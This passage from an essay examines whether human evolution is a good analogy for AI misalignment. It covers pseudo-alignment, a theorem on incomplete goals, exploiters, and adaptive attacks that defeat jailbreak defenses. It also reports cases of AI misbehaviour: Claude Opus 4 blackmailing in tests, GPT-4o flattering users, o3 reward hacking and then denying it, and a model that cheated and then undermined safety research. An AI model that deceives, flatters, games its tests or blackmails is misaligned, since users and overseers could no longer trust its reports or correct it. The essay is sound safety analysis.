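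A forecast, unlike an existence proof, depends on what caused the human failures. The upgrade that led to Oreos included an industry that tested recipes and kept those that sold. If that testing caused most of the harm, anyone who extends the example to AI has to say what would do the equivalent testing there.

### The parts in each version

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes prefers to compare AI programmers to an imagined designer called Ev, who built humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have many descendants. Ev gave them brains that learn, innate rewards such as sweetness, and innate punishments such as pain. In this comparison, AI training corresponds to what one person learns over a lifetime, and the trained AI to an adult. Ev then left people alone and returned to find them following fashions, taking drugs to reduce the appetite Ev gave them, and exploring video game worlds from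 a chair. Byrnes thinks programmers should expect similar surprises even if they design an AI's rewards carefully. One critic replied that much has stayed the same. For example, people still avoid injury, even from new dangers such as cars.

Quintin Pope also thinks learning within a lifetime is the closer match, but he draws a more optimistic conclusion. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) argues against the idea that an AI's abilities could suddenly spread to many new areas while its good behavior does not. In his view, each person learns from birth, so a forager and an office worker are the results of separate training runs of roughly the same learning system on different data. Humans were therefore not trained in the ancestral environment and then deployed in the modern one.

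*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes that training an AI for a task is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. A breeder has a purpose and looks at each generation before choosing which animals to breed next. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, has suggested that if able and friendly people carefully bred intelligent creatures to be friendly too, this would probably keep working until the creatures were far more able than humans are now. But breeders also get results they didn't want. People who bred dogs for flat faces got dogs that struggle to breathe, because they selected for appearance and paid too little attention to the airways.

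| Version | What does the training | What it produces | What changes afterward | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Natural selection | The human brain | Brains plan new kinds of behavior | None |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Natural selection | Human desires | People gain intelligence and technology | None |
| Byrnes | Innate rewards, over a lifetime | An adult | Civilization develops without the designer | None |
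| Pope | Experience, over a lifetime | An adult | New generations grow up with different experience | None |
| Selective breeding | A breeder's choices | A breed | The breeder continues to choose | None |

The last column is the same in every row. Junk food appears in several of these arguments, but the companies that tune it do not. One could add exploiters to most versions fairly easily. In Pope's version, for example, a company that advertises to children would be supplying some of their training data.

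### Failure without an adversary

If unaimed novelty caused most of the human failures, then a drive can fail without anyone trying to make it fail. Hubinger and colleagues give a simple example of how this could happen to an AI. Developers train a system to navigate mazes by rewarding it for reaching a door. Every door in training happens to be red, so a system that seeks doors and a system that seeks red things get the same score. If the developers then put the trained system in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it may go to the red objects. It would still be good at mazes, but would use that skill for the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system pseudo-aligned, because its goal matches the intended one only under training conditions.

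Low fertility fits this pattern best. Nobody designed schools and offices to reduce births, and people who choose small families plan their lives competently, often with great care for the children they have. This supports concern about distribution shift. It also suggests that developers testing an AI in new conditions should check for more than breakdowns in competence, because a pseudo-aligned system might appear to work very well.

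Pope would deny that the human cases show this. If foragers and office workers had different training, the differences between them don't show how an already trained system behaves when conditions change. This is a serious objection to simple comparisons of ancient and modern people.

People who change surroundings as adults are a better test, because they did much of their learning beforehand. East German adults ate more novel Western food once it reached their shops in 1990. They were still learning, so this could be called further training. But newborns already like sweetness, and people can enjoy chocolate the first time they eat it. In Pope's terms, an innate reward that worked on the old training data gives bad results on the new data. This failure still involves no adversary, but it lies in the reward rather than in a finished mind. It suggests that AI developers should recheck a reward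 when they reuse it in a new training environment.

Pope also objects that natural selection never supervises learning. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one small change to the population's genes. Selection can't correct a person who starts to want things that won't help them reproduce. To repeat this, developers would have to build a learner whose rewards left out human values, give it billions of times more learning than the process that designed it, and never intervene. Pope thinks this would be an obviously dangerous way to build AI. Developers can instead examine a system, change its training and try again.

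A commenter on the essay asked whether AIs that reason at great length before answering bring these conditions closer. Another replied that developers can train on the reasoning itself, whereas an organism's experiences don't enter its genes.

Retraining helps only if developers notice that something is wrong. Another page of the book's supplement, on why an AI's aims may differ from those its training rewarded, gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might end up liking bright colors, smooth arm movements or approving looks from its owner. All of these motives lead to a red barn, so developers can't tell from the barn which one the AI has.

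The supplement's *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* therefore draws its evidence from unusual situations. It acknowledges that modern AIs are helpful to most users most of the time, but describes some behavior in edge cases as worrying, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The blackmail occurred in tests that evaluators had built to look for such behavior. It is good evidence that a gap existed, but weaker evidence that ordinary changes in conditions would have exposed it. The tests also gave developers a chance to correct the fault, as Pope would expect.

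Critics of the analogy also point out that selection can't set a person's goals directly. It changes genes, which then build a brain. Training directly adjusts the AI's equivalent of a brain, so selection's failure to produce people who care only about fitness is poor evidence that training must fail too.

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI training differs from evolution, but think the difference could make matters worse. Human DNA holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, so selection had to favor simple solutions. The simplest way to make people who looked like good friends was often to make people who really were. An AI trained by gradient descent can store vast numbers of patterns, so it could learn to talk like a friend without being one. They also advise readers to use biological analogies with care. Their argument about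 friendship is plausible, but it relies on differences between AI training and evolution, which makes the human cases less useful as evidence.

### A capable system and an incomplete goal

If the human failures came from people's own search for ways to satisfy their drives, they would suggest that a capable AI might change its surroundings to suit its proxies, and not only fail when conditions change around it. People refined sugar because they wanted sweetness without having to look for fruit, and they invented the pill because they wanted sex without pregnancy.

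*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that such a search must end badly under certain conditions. In its model, a person cares about *L* features of the world but can give a robot a goal that mentions only *J* < *L* of them. The person would like more of every feature, but limited resources force a choice between them. The robot then changes the world to score as high as it can on the goal it was given.

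If the world settles into a final state, every feature missing from the robot's goal ends up at its lowest possible level. If a missing feature were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature in its goal. That would raise its score, so the world would not have settled.

The lowest possible level may still be tolerable. Their main theorem adds two conditions under which the person ends up worse off than any limit they care to name:

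1. Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Precisely, for every level of utility *u*, the possible states with a utility of at least *u* form a closed and bounded set.
2. At least one of the missing features can fall low enough.

If the first condition holds, the guarantee covers every incomplete goal and every method of pursuing it. Otherwise the guarantee fails, because the robot can pursue at least one incomplete goal without limit while the person's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. The first condition is met, for example, when features add to utility and use resources independently of one another, each extra unit of a feature uses at least some fixed minimum of resources, and the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks toward zero as a feature grows.

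Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a platform that ranks posts. Its designer cares about advertising revenue (*A*), the quality of people's engagement (*B*), the diversity of content (*C*) and the wellbeing of the community (*D*):

*U* = *A* + *B* + *C* + *D*, where *A*² + *B*² + *C*² + *D*² ≤ 100

The goal includes only *A* and *B*, which are easier to measure. Suppose the platform starts with *A* and *B* at 1 and *C* and *D* at 7 (invented values), and that no feature can fall below zero. Utility is then 16. As the software raises *A* and *B* equally, utility rises at first, reaching its maximum of 20 when all four features are at 5. But the software continues until *A* and *B* are about 7.1 and *C* and *D* are zero. Utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

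A designer who checked the platform only during the first half of this process would conclude that the goal was working. The final loss is modest because the missing features cannot fall below zero. The theorem's extreme result requires that they can fall much further.

Low fertility resembles this model in some ways. People have limited time and money, and those who spend more on careers, comfort or one child's education have less left to raise more children. But most people want children for their own sake, so their goal includes children, and births don't fall to zero. People also often stop when things are good enough, which the robot never does. The human case therefore makes the mechanism easier to believe but doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

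Self-directed search can also repair a failure. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* argues that sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener that the book cites as a strange human taste, brings people's behavior closer to what selection favored where sugar is plentiful enough to harm health and fertility. People also don't starve from filling up on it. Whether a search for proxies does harm therefore depends on what else the searcher cares about. People who invent sweeteners usually want to stay healthy, but an AI might have no equivalent wish.

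Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the loss. One is for the robot to leave every feature missing from its goal unchanged, although this is hard when nobody can list those features. The other is for the person to keep changing the goal so that it includes the features that currently bring the most utility for the resources they use. In the platform example, this ratio is 1 divided by twice the feature's level. At the start it is 0.5 for *A* and *B* but only about 0.07 for *C* and *D*, so the goal should include *A* and *B*. When all four reach 5, the ratio is 0.1 for each, and the designer should stop the software.

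This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for the person to respond, and doesn't prevent the person from changing its goal. Natural selection could not respond fast enough to contraceptives and schools, which spread within a few generations. Developers can respond much faster. Much of Pope's disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about whether developers will still be fast enough when AIs are far more capable than people, and whether such AIs will allow their goals to be changed.

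### When someone searches for the weak point

If most of the damage required an exploiter, human drives might have coped tolerably with abundance and screens until companies began to test what people couldn't resist. For AI, this would support worrying more about people who deliberately manipulate a system than about a system that drifts into harmful behavior by itself.

A defender of the original analogy can correctly reply that an exploiter only finds a gap that was already there. The cola company did not create the liking for sweetness, and the maze system seeks red things whether or not anyone puts a red object in its way. So exploitation can't refute the claim that training leaves gaps.

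But how much harm the gap does depends partly on whether someone is searching for it. Suppose one in every million possible inputs makes an AI misbehave. A user who sends it 1,000 random inputs has about a 0.1% chance of finding one. An attacker who tries ten million will find about ten and can then use them as often as they like. New conditions can also expose a gap by accident, as the beer bottle did with the beetles, so an AI isn't necessarily safe just because no one is attacking it.

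*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed how large this difference can be. Nasr and colleagues examined 12 defenses meant to stop people from tricking language models into breaking their rules. Most of the defenses had let through almost no attacks when their inventors tested them. Nasr and colleagues then used attacks that adapted to each defense, trying many variants and building on those that came closest to working. Against most of the defenses, these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, exploiting existing weaknesses that a fixed set of tests had rarely found.

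An exploiter can also widen a gap if its target is still learning. Years of advertising may change even what people want on reflection. An AI that doesn't learn during use is safer in this respect, but developers often train the next version on users' reactions to the last one, so users can gradually shape how later versions behave.

People can also be the ones exploited. Developers commonly train chatbots on human ratings. This process meets the first two tests for an exploiter, because it tries different answers and strengthens those that people approve of, even if those answers don't help them. It is less clear whether it meets the third test, which is that the exploiter gains from the response. The training method gains nothing from approval, but the company may gain customers.

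In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI said that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this probably weakened the influence of the main reward, which had limited flattery. A small trial among users had gone well, although some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off.

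Yudkowsky and Soares present flattery by chatbots as an instinct like the squirrel's, and one that does most harm when a user is at risk of psychosis. Both novelty and exploitation may be at work. Few of the people who rate answers are likely to be in that state, so the harm to such users comes partly from a change in conditions. The flattery itself needed no such change, because training favored answers that raters approved of, and flattery was a good way to win approval. In this respect the chatbot is more like the snack, which was tuned to appeal to people, than like the person who eats it.

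### How badly humans failed

All of these lessons assume that human drives failed badly enough to serve as a warning. Sotala thinks they mostly didn't. He argues that selection gave people many desires, including care for their children, and a way of weighing them against one another, rather than a single goal. Foragers had smaller families than farmers, and some limited them by neglecting newborns, so choosing between children and other things is not new. On this view, people today mostly have the same desires as their ancestors but weigh them differently because their circumstances differ.

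Sotala accepts that behavior can change by some unknown amount in new conditions. He rejects the stronger claim that human history shows AIs will by default go catastrophically wrong. He suggests that an AI trained from the start for one explicit aim might keep to it more reliably than humans, whose desires compete.

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell applies his optimism about human numbers to AI. Human extinction caused by AI, the feared outcome, would score zero by the standard of human aims. Humans score very high by the standard of evolution, so he reasons that the comparison points to great success in aligning AI. He adds that selection protected the human result in several ways. Many individuals can fail to reproduce without endangering the species, and if too many did, genes that make people want children would become more common.

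The failure is partial by the standard of fitness, since people have fewer children than they could raise but most still want some. An AI that failed in the same way would do much of what its developers intended and neglect the rest. This is some evidence against the most pessimistic forecasts. But Cannell's layers of protection depend on many different individuals and many generations in which to recover. If developers run millions of copies of a single AI, all of them may share the same fault. The comparison would be more reassuring if there were many independently trained AIs and enough time to replace the bad ones before they did lasting damage.

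### Direct evidence from AI systems

By 2026, some critics were arguing that the analogy with evolution was no longer useful. Twenty years earlier, when nobody could study a capable AI, a loose comparison may have been a reasonable basis for a guess. Researchers can now train systems and observe how they behave in conditions unlike those of their training. Similarly, someone estimating how many people a war between two armies would kill would rely on detailed information about those armies, if they had it, rather than on the average of all past wars.

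This argument is convincing for questions that an experiment can answer. Experiments on AI systems can also separate the effects of changed conditions from those of optimization pressure, meaning a search for whatever scores highest on a proxy. These effects are very hard to separate in studies of humans.

In June 2025 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported how often OpenAI's model o3 got a high score on its tests without doing the work as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. o3 did this in 30.4% of attempts on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another. METR thought the difference was probably because the model could see the scoring code in the first set. The two sets also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show exactly how much seeing the code mattered. The fault resembles self-directed search, because the model looked for ways to satisfy the measure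 and found more when it could see how the measure worked. It wasn't simple confusion about an unfamiliar task, since o3 answered no all ten times when METR asked it after such attempts whether it had done what the user intended.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic produced both kinds of failure in a single experiment. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to those tasks, for example by trying to undermine AI safety research.

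The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. Afterward it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved on longer tasks with software tools. Without any attack on the model, optimization pressure had produced the fault, and the difference between chats and longer tasks then determined where it appeared.

Safety retraining worked when the researchers used a wider range of situations, and preventing the cheating also worked. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks stopped the misbehavior from spreading, although the model still cheated. These results support Pope's view that developers can correct a system, as long as they test it in the conditions where the fault appears. They also support Hubinger and colleagues' concern that good behavior in familiar conditions can hide a fault.

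Direct evidence is limited too, because Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with AIs much more capable than the ones researchers have studied. A fault that developers can find and correct in a current model might be harder to find in a system that understands the tests better than they do. The human cases don't fill this gap well either, since no one has observed what natural selection would have produced if it could inspect and retrain people.

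The table shows what the human cases would support on each view of what went wrong.

| Main cause of the human failures | What this supports | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Unaimed novelty | A system can fail in new conditions with no adversary, so developers should test both it and its rewards there | How often AIs fail this way, and whether developers can notice and retrain in time |
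| Self-directed search | A capable system can reshape its surroundings to suit an incomplete goal, and the early results may look good | Whether AIs will search that hard, and whether people will still be able to change their goals |
| Exploiters | A weakness that rarely matters in ordinary use can do great harm once someone searches for it | Whether an AI would drift into harmful behavior with nobody searching |
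| None, because the drives mostly still work | Selection can produce minds that keep much of what it favored, even after great changes | Whether a partial failure would be tolerable in a system far more powerful than a person |
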